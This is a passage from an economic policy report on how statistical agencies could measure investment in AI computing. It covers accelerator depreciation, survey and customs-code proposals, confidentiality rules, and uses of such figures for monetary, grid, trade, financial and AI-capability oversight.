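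The A100 has lost value at almost exactly the rate for a six-year life, and the V100 at close to the rate for a three-year life. *DumpsterCluster* finds that accelerators lose value faster as they age, but the stock formula applies the same rate every year, so it will tend to use too high a rate for new machines and too low a rate for old ones. The evidence is thin, since it covers two products and listings on one website. The shortage of early 2026 may also have held up the price of the A100.

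An agency also has to avoid counting obsolescence twice. Much of the A100's fall in price came from newer chips that offered cheaper computing, and a quality-adjusted price index already allows for that. If the price of new computing fell by 23 percent a year throughout, the A100's own ageing reduced its price by only 1 − 0.73 / 0.77, or about 5 percent a year. The same calculation gives about 32 percent for the V100. An agency that deflated investment with the quality-adjusted index and then depreciated the A100 by the full 27 percent would underestimate the real stock.

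A count of installed computing needs neither resale values nor depreciation rates. A V100 does as many calculations per second as it did in 2018, and *DumpsterCluster* describes how to run a language model with 70 billion parameters on these $60 cards. In H100-equivalents, an accelerator should count in full until its owner retires it:

installed computing = last year's installed computing − retired chips + new chips

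To measure how much computing capacity is in use, a statistical agency needs to know when companies switch their machines off. Companies may do this long after the machines have lost nearly all their value, or much sooner if a data center needs the electricity for newer chips.

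## How an agency could collect and publish the figures

The quickest way to produce an official figure is to estimate it from data that agencies and private firms already hold, as BEA does for tourism. New survey questions and finer product codes would give better figures, but they take years to introduce. A short questionnaire sent only to the companies that own most of the accelerators could be quick and accurate, as long as the agency can publish the results without revealing what any one company spent.

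### BEA's planned account

Highfill and colleagues suggest building an AI satellite account from product categories in chip manufacturing, software, computer and data services, and research. BEA would need outside data to isolate AI's share of each category, and would then trace that output to industries.

| Area | Possible sources | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Trade statistics, IDC's tracker of AI infrastructure revenue, chip companies' annual reports | Trade codes mix AI chips with others, IDC charges for its data, and annual reports may not separate US from foreign production |
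| Software and services | Private vendors' data, company reports, government counts of data scientists and similar occupations | The same people also do work unrelated to AI |
| Research | National Science Foundation surveys, federal budget documents | The surveys have asked about AI only irregularly since 2019, and budget documents are hard to search |
| Prices | Private price data | No agency collects prices for AI products as such |

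BEA has used IDC's data to estimate cloud services for its digital economy account. It prefers government data because they are more representative and more companies respond. The occupational counts look like the weakest source. Highfill and colleagues suggest using them as an upper limit for other estimates, but pay is a poor upper limit in a business whose largest cost may be machines.

Tracing the output to industries also requires an assumption about how inputs and pay divide between AI and other services. Suppose the hosting industry sells $300 billion of services, buys $120 billion of inputs and pays its staff $60 billion, which leaves value added of $180 billion. If outside data show that AI services bring in $100 billion of the sales, a simple method assigns AI a third of each total, including $60 billion of value added and $20 billion of pay. But a hall of accelerators costs far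 more than a hall of ordinary servers and doesn't need proportionally more technicians, so AI's share of pay is probably below $20 billion.

A satellite account of this kind measures what the United States produces, which is not the same as what it invests. On the hypothetical campus, $850 million of the $1 billion came from abroad, and a production account would leave that out. BEA could still get an investment figure from the same tables, because the use side shows how much of each product businesses bought as fixed investment. It would have to estimate AI's share separately for each type of buyer. Suppose the country's supply of computers is worth $400 billion, of which $200 billion is accelerator servers:

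| Billion dollars | All computers | AI at a uniform 50 percent | Accelerator servers actually bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business investment | 300 | 150 | 180 |
| Households | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Exports | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 400 | 200 | 200 |

The uniform share understates AI investment by $30 billion because it assigns accelerator servers to households.

In June 2026, BEA's director, Arora (2026), promised "groundbreaking experimental statistics" on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year. They do not seem to have appeared by early December. BEA's page on new statistics, revised after the executive order of September 29, still describes the release as a plan. None of the 17 special topics that BEA listed in mid-2026 is AI. The word "size" suggests a share of GDP, like BEA's figure for the digital economy, so the release may not include investment.

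Highfill and colleagues say a new account requires permanent economists, computer specialists and administrators, data from private vendors, and sometimes contracts with outside experts. They don't give its cost. The money usually comes from Congress through a budget initiative, or from another agency. They say a new account often takes years, much of it spent consulting experts on definitions. Their paper came out in January 2025, so even experimental estimates will have taken almost two years if BEA meets its deadline.

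### New survey questions

The Census Bureau's Annual Integrated Economic Survey, which combines seven older business surveys, already asks companies about their capital spending. A proposal from October 2025 would add a question about AI investment. The survey is a sensible place for it because companies must respond and already report related spending there.

The wording of the question matters more than the choice of survey. The Census Bureau's 1998 question about software failed because companies didn't record most of their software as an asset. They do record servers as assets, so a finance department can look up what it spent on servers that contain accelerators, but it would have to guess what it spent on "AI".

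Companies will answer a survey question about AI. When the National Science Foundation first asked about AI research, in its 2019 research survey, 2,590 companies reported some. In a related survey that year, about 0.5 percent of businesses said they had sold AI technologies in 2016–2018. Both surveys would miss most computing investment, because research budgets include servers only as yearly depreciation or cloud bills.

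Most newer surveys measure AI use. In Britain, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covers what businesses spend on AI-related activity and plan to invest in it, along with staff use and barriers to adoption. Such a survey can show how far AI has spread through the economy, but not how many servers the country bought, because a typical business rents its AI from someone else.

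General surveys also take up the time of businesses that have nothing to report. The Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*), or 5.2 million questionnaires a year. If everyone answered, an extra one-minute question would take about 87,000 hours. If 150 data center owners each spent 40 hours on a much longer form, it would take 6,000 hours. At $80 an hour, that would cost them $480,000, very little compared with what they invest.

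BEA's economists expect changes to government data collection to take "many years". That seems right for a new survey, but changing an existing one can be faster. The Census Bureau changed the AI question in the survey it runs every two weeks in November 2025 and had comparable results again by February 2026. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget must approve most questionnaires that go to ten or more respondents, after 90 days of public comment. Waiting for money and for a second year of data, which an agency needs to calculate growth, usually takes longer.

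### Finer codes for products, industries and trade

The United States revises its industry and product codes every five years, and the next revision is due in 2027. The 2022 product codes separate industrial robots for lifting and loading from other industrial robots, and they include codes for unmanned warships. Accelerators, however, have no code of their own and fall under broad headings for semiconductors. Highfill and colleagues expect the 2027 revision to divide robots further, perhaps by the materials they work on.

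A separate industry code for data centers would be of limited help. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), Britain's statistical agency, explains in an August 2026 article on data centers in the national accounts that British surveys record investment under the main activity of the business that reports it. A property company's data centers therefore count under real estate, even though the sites themselves have the code for data processing and hosting. Britain has a new industry classification, SIC 2026, but the ONS won't use it in the national accounts until at least 2031 and says the change won't make data centers any more visible.

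Product and trade codes avoid this problem because they classify equipment regardless of who owns it. The international customs codes change only about every five years, and the next version takes effect in 2028. But the United States adds its own final digits to these codes and can change them twice a year. A US code for servers that contain accelerators could therefore provide monthly figures within about a year. This would be the cheapest improvement available, since importers already file the forms and BEA already uses import data in its estimates.

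Such a code would miss accelerators that arrive as loose boards, unless boards had their own code, and would count servers that the importer later sends abroad. Chip designs also change quickly, so a definition based on a particular speed or type of memory could be out of date before the next revision.

### A short questionnaire for data center owners

To separate AI from ordinary cloud computing directly, an agency has to ask the companies that own the machines. Since 2024 the EU has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power to report their energy use and server capacity each year to a European database. The reports don't cover spending, but they show that operators can supply data for each site.

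A minimal survey could have eight questions, each covering one site and one year. Equipment would count in the year it arrives, not the year the company pays for it.

| Question | Why the agency needs it |
|---|---|
| Where is the site, and who owns the building and the machines? | To match landlords with tenants and count each asset once |
| What did you spend on the building, power and cooling? | To measure structures |
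| What did servers with accelerators cost, including those on finance leases and those you had built from parts? | To include servers that never pass through an ordinary sale |
| What did other servers cost? | To measure ordinary computing |
| What did storage and networking cost, and how much serves only accelerators or only other servers? | To reduce the shared costs |
| How much accelerator time went to your own AI work, to your other work, and to customers whose use you don't know? | To correct the hardware figure for use |
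| How many accelerators of each model did you install and retire? | To count installed computing |
| What share of next year's server spending will go on accelerators? | To split the cost of buildings that are still under construction |

The agency could then publish a table like the one below, which uses an imaginary country. "Traced" means that the equipment or building serves only that kind of computing.

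| Billion dollars | Total | Traced to accelerators | Traced to ordinary servers | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator servers | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary servers | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Storage and networking | 30 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Buildings, power and cooling | 50 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Total | 240 | 152 | 51 | 37 |

If the agency uses accelerators as a proxy for AI, AI computing investment is between $152 billion, which excludes all shared costs, and $189 billion, which includes all $37 billion of them. Splitting the shared costs in proportion to server spending assigns 75 percent of them to AI, for a total of about $180 billion. If the agency published the shared costs in a separate column, readers could apply a different rule themselves.

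The question about accelerator time gives another range. Suppose owners report 75 percent of the time as their own AI work and 5 percent as other work, and don't know what customers did with the remaining 20 percent. AI's share of the $120 billion is then between 75 and 95 percent, or $90 billion to $114 billion. To narrow the range, the agency could ask a sample of customers. It shouldn't make providers guess, because their guesses would probably differ.

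Electricity data could help the agency find the owners. According to the ONS, Britain's energy department matched electricity meters to data centers that serve outside customers. It counted 221 such sites in 2020 and 239 in 2024, while the estimated electricity use of all data centers rose by 41 percent to 4.5 terawatt-hours. The agency would therefore need to update its list to reflect the size of sites as well as their number, since most of the growth came from larger or busier data centers.

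### Publishing figures that come from a handful of companies

US law bars the Census Bureau from publishing figures that reveal an individual company's answers, and other countries have similar rules. This is an obstacle to publishing figures on AI computing because a few hyperscalers do most of the investing. Even a total can reveal one company's investment if its rivals know enough to work backward.

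Agencies commonly test for this with the p-percent rule:

remainder = total − largest company − second largest company

The agency publishes the total only if the combined spending of all companies except the two largest is at least p percent of the largest company's spending. The rule assumes that the second largest company is trying to discover how much the largest one spent. It can estimate this by subtracting its own figure from the total, but the estimate will be too high by the amount the other companies spent. Agencies usually keep p secret, but if it were 10, the other companies' combined spending would have to be at least 10 percent of the largest company's.

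| Billion dollars | Whole country | One region |
|---|---|---|
| Largest company | 120 | 50 |
| Second largest | 100 | 30 |
| All others | 180 | 2 |
| Total | 400 | 82 |
| Second largest company's estimate of the largest | 300 | 52 |
| Error in that estimate | 150 percent | 4 percent |

The national total passes easily, even if only five companies make it up, but the regional total fails. Concentration is thus a much bigger problem for figures by region or type of chip than for a single national figure.

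The test is too lenient in one respect, because listed companies already publish a lot about their spending. Suppose the second largest company can use such reports to estimate the other three companies' combined $180 billion to within $10 billion. It can then work out that the largest spent between $110 billion and $130 billion, which is within about 8 percent of the actual figure. An agency would have to check what rivals could learn from annual reports before relying on the formula.

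The usual remedies all cost something:

- **Coarser cells.** The agency can merge the region with its neighbours. It must do this in every table, because a reader who knows the national total and all the other regions can find the missing one by subtraction.
- **Consent.** Companies can agree to publication, but one agreement may not be enough. If the largest company in the region agrees and the second largest refuses, the largest can still subtract its own $50 billion from $82 billion and learn that its rival spent at most $32 billion, when the true figure is $30 billion.
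- **Delay.** Old figures matter less to competitors, which may make companies readier to consent. The arithmetic doesn't change, though, so delay by itself doesn't satisfy the rule.
- **An index.** The agency can publish growth without the level, for example 100 in one year and 160 in the next. This works until somebody finds a good estimate of the level in any one year.
- **Noise.** The agency can multiply each company's figure by a random factor before adding them up.

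Adding noise looks like the most promising method for AI investment figures. Suppose the five national companies invest 120, 100, 80, 60 and 40, and the agency multiplies these by 1.08, 0.93, 1.10, 0.91 and 1.07. The published total is 408 instead of 400, an error of 2 percent, because the changes mostly cancel out. In the region, factors of 1.08, 0.93 and 1.10 would change the total from 82 to 84.1. If the second largest company subtracted its own investment from that total, it would estimate the largest company's at 54.1, which is 8 percent too high, and it couldn't tell how large the error was. If the agency keeps each company's factor the same from year to year, growth rates also stay fairly accurate.

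An estimate from public company reports or purchased data doesn't raise this problem, because no respondent gave the numbers in confidence. That is a practical advantage of BEA's planned account over a questionnaire. US law allows the Census Bureau and BEA to share business records for statistical purposes, so BEA could check its estimates against survey figures that neither agency may publish.

### Plans in the United States and abroad

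Brookings proposes two stages. In the near term, agencies would publish a Generative AI Intensity Index that combines surveys with usage data from AI providers to show adoption by sector and region. Later they would change the national and satellite accounts to show AI-related capital and services separately, along with the effects on work and on how households spend their time. Brookings also wants an interagency task force and wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead work on standards for measuring AI use. The index would probably come sooner than any investment figure, but it would measure use, which can grow quickly while investment falls.

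Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, ask agencies to begin AI satellite accounts now, "before the measurement gap becomes a policy gap". New accelerators add nothing to their measure, AI GDP, so an agency that adopted only that measure would still lack a separate line for investment. Brookings comes closer to asking for one, since its list includes AI-related capital. Neither plan deals with concentration. Very few companies run the large AI models, so concentration would affect the provider data that Brookings wants even more than it would affect a survey.

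Britain has gone furthest in explaining its plans. The ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, last revised in September 2026, describes an account that will regroup existing activity around AI. (The 2025 SNA uses "thematic account" for what BEA calls a satellite account.) The ONS has chosen the product categories it considers relevant to AI and explained each choice, but it has no estimates yet. It lists residency and economic ownership among the unsolved problems. Both matter a great deal in Britain, where foreign companies own many of the largest data centers.

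Data center investment is harder to identify in British data than in American data. The Census Bureau publishes a monthly series for data center construction, while the ONS includes this construction in "private industrial new work", together with factories and warehouses. The ONS counts servers as ICT equipment, but stand-alone racks and back-up generators as other machinery.

For now, the closest the ONS can come to measuring AI computing investment is a wider category, investment in digital infrastructure. *UK digital infrastructure just tripled on paper, not on site* (Stan, 2026) reports that this came to £11.2 billion in 2025, three times the figure under the ONS's old method. Under the new method, investment fell by 4 percent that year, while Britain's imports of computers and communication equipment rose by £4.7 billion. Both figures can be right because the imports include household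 phones and goods for resale, but customs data don't show how much went into data centers. The ONS article that presents the wider measure discusses the role of data centers and AI but doesn't separate them from the rest.

Elsewhere, official work mostly measures AI use. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks businesses each year whether they use AI, and Statistics Canada asks a similar question in its regular survey of business conditions. The answers are recorded as yes or no, so a company that spends 20 euros a month on a chatbot counts the same as one that fills a data hall with AI chips.

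### The case against an AI account

Anyone who proposes an AI account has to deal with an unstable subject, because changes in wording could produce most of an apparent boom. In the Census Bureau's two-weekly survey, about 13 percent of businesses with 250 or more employees used AI in September 2025, and 40.7 percent did in October 2026. The earlier question asked about AI in producing goods or services, while the later one covers any business function, so Willison's chart marks the two series as not comparable. The threefold increase in Britain's digital infrastructure figure also came from a change of method.

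Agencies can reduce the risk that a change in wording makes figures incomparable over time. If the Census Bureau had asked half its sample the old question and the other half the new one for a few months, it could have measured the effect of the wording and linked the two series. Agencies can also publish the components of an account, so that readers can rebuild the old total after a change. Questions about hardware are safer still, because "Did you buy servers with accelerators?" means the same thing whether the government calls the technology artificial intelligence or super intelligence.

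Funding is a harder problem. Equitable Growth's *An economic statistical agenda for the next presidential administration and U.S. Congress* asks policymakers to "save an essential statistical system" as well as to add new measures. An agency struggling to maintain its unemployment and price figures could reasonably postpone an AI account. By contrast, the Tony Blair Institute argues that Britain's ONS may be unprepared for the changes AI brings if it concentrates on fixing past failures. Special accounts can also lapse. The latest estimates on BEA's *Digital Economy* page date from December 2023 and cover 2017 to 2022, so the account closest to AI ends just as the AI boom begins.

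Both arguments have some merit, but they apply more to a full account than to a single figure for investment. A customs code and a form for 150 companies would cost much less than a permanent team that estimates AI output, jobs and pay in every industry. They would also be easier to keep if budgets were cut, because the Census Bureau could add them to its existing collections.

Another objection is that an AI account would overlap with existing ones, since the digital economy account already covers software and cloud services, and research has its own account. Highfill and colleagues accept the overlap because each satellite account stands alone and the accounts shouldn't be added together, but readers will add them anyway. Splitting out AI within the existing lines for computers and structures would avoid double counting, because the parts would have to sum to a total that BEA already publishes.

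Agencies can also answer some questions about AI from existing statistics, without creating a new account. BEA's *Research Spotlight* describes how Highfill and Samuels used BEA's current industry data to compare industries before and after 2022. In their main model, they found that AI was associated with higher productivity. The economists Coyle and Poquiz want agencies to put more effort into measuring tasks and outcomes, such as the quality of a service, which an account of equipment would not show. If the aim is to find out whether AI makes the economy more productive, they are probably right about where to spend additional money. But measuring tasks and outcomes would not show how much computing a country is building for AI. For that, the cheapest useful step is still a code for accelerator servers.

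## What the missing figures mean for policymakers following AI progress

Officials already make decisions that depend on how much computing capacity companies are building for AI. Central banks, grid planners and AI safety regulators need different figures but mostly use the same few: hyperscalers' capital spending, investment in computers, and imports.

### Interest rates and growth forecasts

The Federal Reserve needs to know how much of current demand comes from AI construction, how much of that spending goes to foreign suppliers, and whether companies would keep building if borrowing cost more. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), the minutes of the Fed's June 2026 meeting mention AI more than 20 times, up from one mention a year earlier. Almazora (2026) reported that by October, officials increasingly treated the AI boom as a lasting source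 of inflation.

On November 18, the Fed published the minutes of its late-October meeting. Almost all officials thought more rate increases would probably be appropriate, and many said that demand for AI-related products was raising the prices of consumer technology. The next day Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI investment had accounted for roughly 65 percent of US growth over the past three quarters. *'Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports both, along with Slok's caution that the true share is "likely somewhat smaller" after subtracting imported equipment.

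Subtracting imports may substantially reduce AI's measured contribution to growth. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* gives quarterly estimates by Soto and colleagues at the Fed. In the last quarter of 2025, AI-related spending added 0.75 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports and 0.14 after. In the first quarter of 2026, it added 0.73 points after subtracting imports, which implies about 1.18 before. BEA first put growth in that quarter at 2.1 percent and later at 2.5 percent. AI's share of that quarter's growth could therefore be anywhere from 29 percent (0.73 / 2.5) to 56 percent (1.18 / 2.1), depending on whether imports are subtracted and which growth estimate is used.

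Revisions to growth figures can substantially change the share of growth attributed to AI investment. Wiseman (2026) reports that growth for the second quarter of 2026 went from 1.5 to 2.2 percent in a single revision. If AI investment contributed one percentage point, its share of growth would be 67 percent before the revision and 45 percent after it.

The Fed should subtract imports from AI computing investment when it forecasts US output, because foreign workers made the imported servers. It should also look at the full amount, including imports, when it judges inflation, because an American company that buys imported servers still competes with households for the memory chips in laptops and phones.

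The Fed also needs to separate AI from other computing to predict how investment will respond to higher rates. Paul Donovan, an economist at UBS, told clients that the Fed had little influence over AI-related demand. That may be true of cash-rich hyperscalers, but BEA's line for computers also includes purchases by smaller businesses that borrow.

Mixing company reports with national accounts exaggerates how much the economy depends on AI. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, compared the roughly $1 trillion that five technology companies may invest in 2027 with total US private investment of about $5.5 trillion, and concluded that AI data centers would make up about 20 percent of that total. But the $1 trillion is the companies' total capital spending, which includes foreign data centers and Amazon's warehouses. If 60 percent of it went into US data centers, as in the earlier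 example of a hypothetical company, they would make up 11 percent of US private investment.

McKay also notes that private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, because housing and other construction have shrunk. Some of the money for data centers might otherwise have gone into housing, so policymakers can't simply subtract AI's contribution from actual growth to find what growth would have been without the AI boom.

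The direct effect of an AI investment bust on US GDP could be modest. In early 2026, the above-trend part of US computer investment ran at roughly $190 billion to $230 billion a year. If it halved, and 80 percent of the equipment came from abroad, US producers would lose about $19 billion to $23 billion a year. If data center construction also halved, from about $50 billion a year, the loss would be around $45 billion, or 0.15 percent of GDP. The larger risk probably lies in share prices. Consumer spending grew at a 3.8 percent annual rate in the second quarter, and Wiseman quotes Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics, who thinks growth increasingly depends on wealthier households spending their gains from AI shares. A better figure for AI investment would not measure how much consumer spending depends on those gains.

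### Electricity and grid planning

A grid planner needs to know how many megawatts each site will draw, and when. Spending is a poor substitute because equipment prices change. In the earlier example, $28.6 billion bought enough accelerators to use 1 gigawatt. If a shortage raises prices by 30 percent, the same money buys only enough for 0.77 gigawatts, and a planner using the old ratio would overestimate demand by 30 percent. About a third of planned data centers never get built, so counting announced projects would inflate the forecast further.

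Counts of computing capacity can mislead too. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is the only leading AI lab that has disclosed its power capacity over several years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the figures to computing capacity:

| End of year | Power (gigawatts) | Computing (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 |
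| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 |

OpenAI's computing grew about 17-fold from 2023 to the end of 2025, while its power use grew 9.5-fold. At the 2023 ratio of power to computing, it would have needed 3.4 gigawatts by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's conversion depends on an assumed mix of chips, so the estimated gain in efficiency partly reflects that assumption. The totals also cover data centers in many places, so they are of little use to any one utility.

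For grid planning, the split between AI and cloud matters mainly for long-range forecasts, because the two may grow at different rates. Once a data center exists, a gigawatt puts the same load on the grid whatever the machines are doing. Local debates about data centers don't need the split either, because most of what worries neighbours doesn't depend on whether a site runs AI or other software. In the November 2026 elections, voters in 44 places approved restrictions on data centers, according to a count that Lichtenberg cites.

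### Trade and industrial policy

A government deciding which imports to exempt from tariffs needs to know who buys each product. Without that data, analysts usually rely on a list of goods that data centers use. Michael Waugh, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, estimates that AI-related products made up 23 percent of US imports in 2025, up from 15 percent in 2023. Computer hardware was about half of that, and the rest included electrical equipment, networking gear and cooling systems, which factories and hospitals also buy. According to Axios, the Trump administration has largely shielded many of these goods from its broad tariffs.

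If the exempt goods are worth $100 billion and the tariff would have been 10 percent, the exemption gives up $10 billion in revenue. If buyers outside AI take 40 percent of the goods, $4 billion of that goes to purchases unrelated to AI. Exempting only accelerator servers would avoid this, but data centers would still pay tariffs on their electrical transformers.

The right measure for industrial policy depends on the goal. A country that wants to make AI equipment should track domestic production, since an investment boom can consist mostly of imports. A country that wants access to computing should track how much its companies can use, wherever the machines are and whoever owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the hardware they use.

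### Financial stability

A financial regulator needs to know who owes money for AI equipment, what the equipment would sell for, and how much AI income supports the debt. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then need to borrow or use savings, but the comparison doesn't show whether AI pays for itself, because the spending includes warehouses and ordinary servers, and the cash comes largely from advertising, retail and older cloud services.

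Anthropic's filing for a share sale, published on October 26, 2026, shows how much risk capital spending figures can miss. Kahn (2026) points out that the company has committed to buying billions of dollars of computing while its customers can leave at any time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. The company spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to the research firm Sacra. At that pace, $800 billion would last about 20 years, so the contracts make sense only if sales keep growing fast. The national accounts do not record these debt-like commitments as investment by Anthropic, and a regulator who added them to cloud providers' capital spending would count many of the same servers twice.

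Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI computing, fell by more than 30 percent in October as investors compared AI infrastructure spending with revenue, according to a Reuters report cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That comparison is a weak reason to sell, though investors may have been right to do so. If a company spends $10 billion on servers that earn $4 billion a year for four years, its spending exceeds its revenue by $6 billion in the first year, but the servers eventually bring in $16 billion before running costs. Comparing a year's AI revenue with that year's depreciation on AI equipment would be fairer, but it requires a figure for the stock of AI equipment.

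### From dollars to capability

People who oversee advanced AI want early warning of large jumps in what models can do. Rising investment looks like a warning, because companies have generally made better models by using more computing. The inference goes from dollars to computing, and from computing to capability:

computing for developing models = (AI spending / price of computing) × share used for development

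The table shows what a doubling of spending on AI computing could mean. The cases are hypothetical, but the changes in price and share are realistic.

| Case | Change in price | Total computing | Development share | Computing for development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips, more research | −20 percent | ×2.5 | 50 to 70 percent | ×3.5 |
| Cheaper chips, same split | −20 percent | ×2.5 | 50 percent throughout | ×2.5 |
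| Shortage, more customers | +30 percent | ×1.5 | 70 to 50 percent | ×1.1 |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that rental prices for computing rose by around 30 percent in 2026. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure over the first nine months of the year was 4.3 times the figure a year earlier, but Sacra reports that $5 billion of it went on short-term computing at higher prices. The company's computing therefore probably grew by less than its spending.

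A national total for AI computing also includes a lot of computing that has little to do with the most advanced models. Epoch AI estimates that the five labs with the most computing used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Cloud customers, smaller developers and recommendation systems used the rest. Outside estimates put recommendation systems at about half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025. OpenAI's share of the world total was between 10 and 15 percent, depending on how long chips sit in warehouses before use.

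Labs can also gain computing without any new investment. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another, from its rival xAI for up to $15 billion a year. The deal moved a large amount of computing from one lab to another, using machines that already existed.

Location causes a similar problem. US figures exclude a data center that a US lab rents in Norway, but the lab can offer a model trained there to Americans the day it is ready. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) explains that training a large model requires tens of thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange data at very high speed. Companies can spread inference over many sites, but they usually keep the accelerators for training together, so a single missing site could matter a great deal.

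The link between computing and capability is even looser. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, used less computing in its final training run than the earlier GPT-4.5. Over the same period, OpenAI's total spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. Someone tracking only the size of training runs would have missed that increase. A fall in investment would not mean that progress had stopped, either, because labs can run better algorithms on the machines they already have. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that better algorithms are the largest source of growth in AI output.

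### Training, inference and experiments

For tracking AI progress, separating model development from inference matters more than separating AI from general cloud computing, because development determines how good the next models will be, while inference shows how much people use existing ones. Suppose a statistician estimates that 70 of a provider's 100 units of computing do AI work. If the true number is 80, the estimate is off by an eighth. But if the share of those 70 units used for development could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent, development could account for anywhere from 21 to 49 units.

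Estimates of the split are scarce and inconsistent:

- *AI Sovereignty* (2026) states that training recently took nearly 70 percent of AI data center capacity.
- Epoch AI finds that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between development and inference in 2025, after giving development a larger share in 2024.
- *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* has OpenAI spending $8.3 billion on research computing and $8.0 billion on inference in 2025, with only $4.5 billion of the inference serving paying users.

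The figures for OpenAI come from company statements and press reports, and some estimates also rely on assumptions. For example, Epoch AI estimated what it cost OpenAI to serve its users from August to December 2025 by assuming that computing rose and fell with revenue.

"Training" can also mean very different things. The final training run produces the model that a company releases, but before it come experiments, failed attempts and models that nobody outside the company ever sees. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research computing when they sold shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those disclosures with the estimated cost of the models the companies released:

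| Company | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 percent |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 percent |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3 percent |

The shares are rough because Denain and Wu had to price each training run by assuming how efficiently the chips worked (mostly 15 to 35 percent of their top speed) and what an hour on one cost ($1.50 to $3.00). The estimated cost of the same run differs almost fivefold between the extremes of these assumptions. The pattern still looks solid, and it appears in smaller projects too. The developers of the Moshi speech model used 71 percent of their computing to design and tune it and less than 4 percent for final training, according to *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026).

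*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applies that ratio to every lab and every year because it has no better data. In Denain and Wu's figures, by contrast, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research computing as on final training runs. The two sources probably draw the line between research and training in different places, but where it is drawn matters for any forecast of how quickly more experiments would speed up progress. It also matters for rules that apply above a certain amount of training computing, since these usually count only the final run.

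Some computing would be hard to classify even in a well-designed survey. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, much of the computing goes into running the model, so it might appear as inference in a data center's logs. The same is true of computing used by a lab's own coding agents, which run finished models to help build new ones.

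### Computing's share of research spending

Those agents are the reason for one proposed statistic. If AI systems take over work from human researchers, a lab should spend relatively more on computing and less on pay. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies track this as the "capital share" of AI research:

capital share = computing costs for research / total research spending × 100

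Suppose a lab spends $3 billion on research computing and $1 billion on everything else, mostly pay, so its capital share is 75 percent. If AI agents let the lab cut pay by $200 million and use $500 million more computing, the share rises to 3.5 / 4.3, or 81 percent. But if computing gets 40 percent more expensive and nothing else changes, the share rises to 4.2 / 5.2, which is also 81 percent. Chan and colleagues accept that the capital share can't distinguish these cases, and add that a larger training run would also raise it.

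One suggestion is to combine the capital share with a breakdown of how labs use their computing. If agents were doing more of the research, internal inference would take up a growing part of a lab's computing, which a price rise alone wouldn't cause. The breakdown is harder to get than the capital share. Labs probably track their computing closely, but they would have to agree on categories, and the figures would reveal a lot to competitors.

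The capital share also has little room to rise at a lab that already spends most of its research budget on computing. If pay makes up 10 percent of research spending and AI halves it, the capital share rises only from 90 to about 95 percent, despite a large amount of automation. In a small project, the share can change greatly when AI replaces one person. *TasteVal* (2026), a test that compares AI systems with human experts on research tasks, prices an expert at $119 an hour and an H100 at $2.50 an hour. A project that uses an expert for 10 hours and one H100 for 40 hours would spend $1,190 on pay and $100 on computing, a capital share of 8 percent. Replacing the expert with an AI system would raise it to 100 percent.

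An official survey could collect the capital share more easily than AI investment. Research surveys record yearly depreciation and cloud bills, which miss an investment boom but correctly measure what a year of research costs. Chan and colleagues rate collecting the capital share as highly feasible because companies already track research costs for budgets and taxes. They recommend that governments develop confidential reporting, possibly with published industry-wide totals. Those totals would face the same disclosure limits as investment totals. They also warn that companies might understate automation if they feared regulation, and that most such measures reveal automation only after it has happened.

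### Private trackers and official figures

There is a reasonable case for leaving all this to private researchers and company filings. Epoch AI publishes estimates for individual labs within months, while official surveys are much slower. Goldschlag notes in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that by mid-2026 the Census Bureau's main annual business survey had published results only for 2023. The 2025 round is due to ask about spending on AI technologies, but at that pace the answers won't appear before the second half of 2027. OpenAI's computing grew 17-fold in two years, so a figure that old would be far out of date.

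Private estimates are quick but incomplete. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because Google doesn't publish how it divides its machines between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. The estimate for OpenAI is better only because the company chose to disclose its power use, and companies can stop disclosing such information. According to Chan and colleagues, many leading developers stopped reporting the computing used for their models after 2024.

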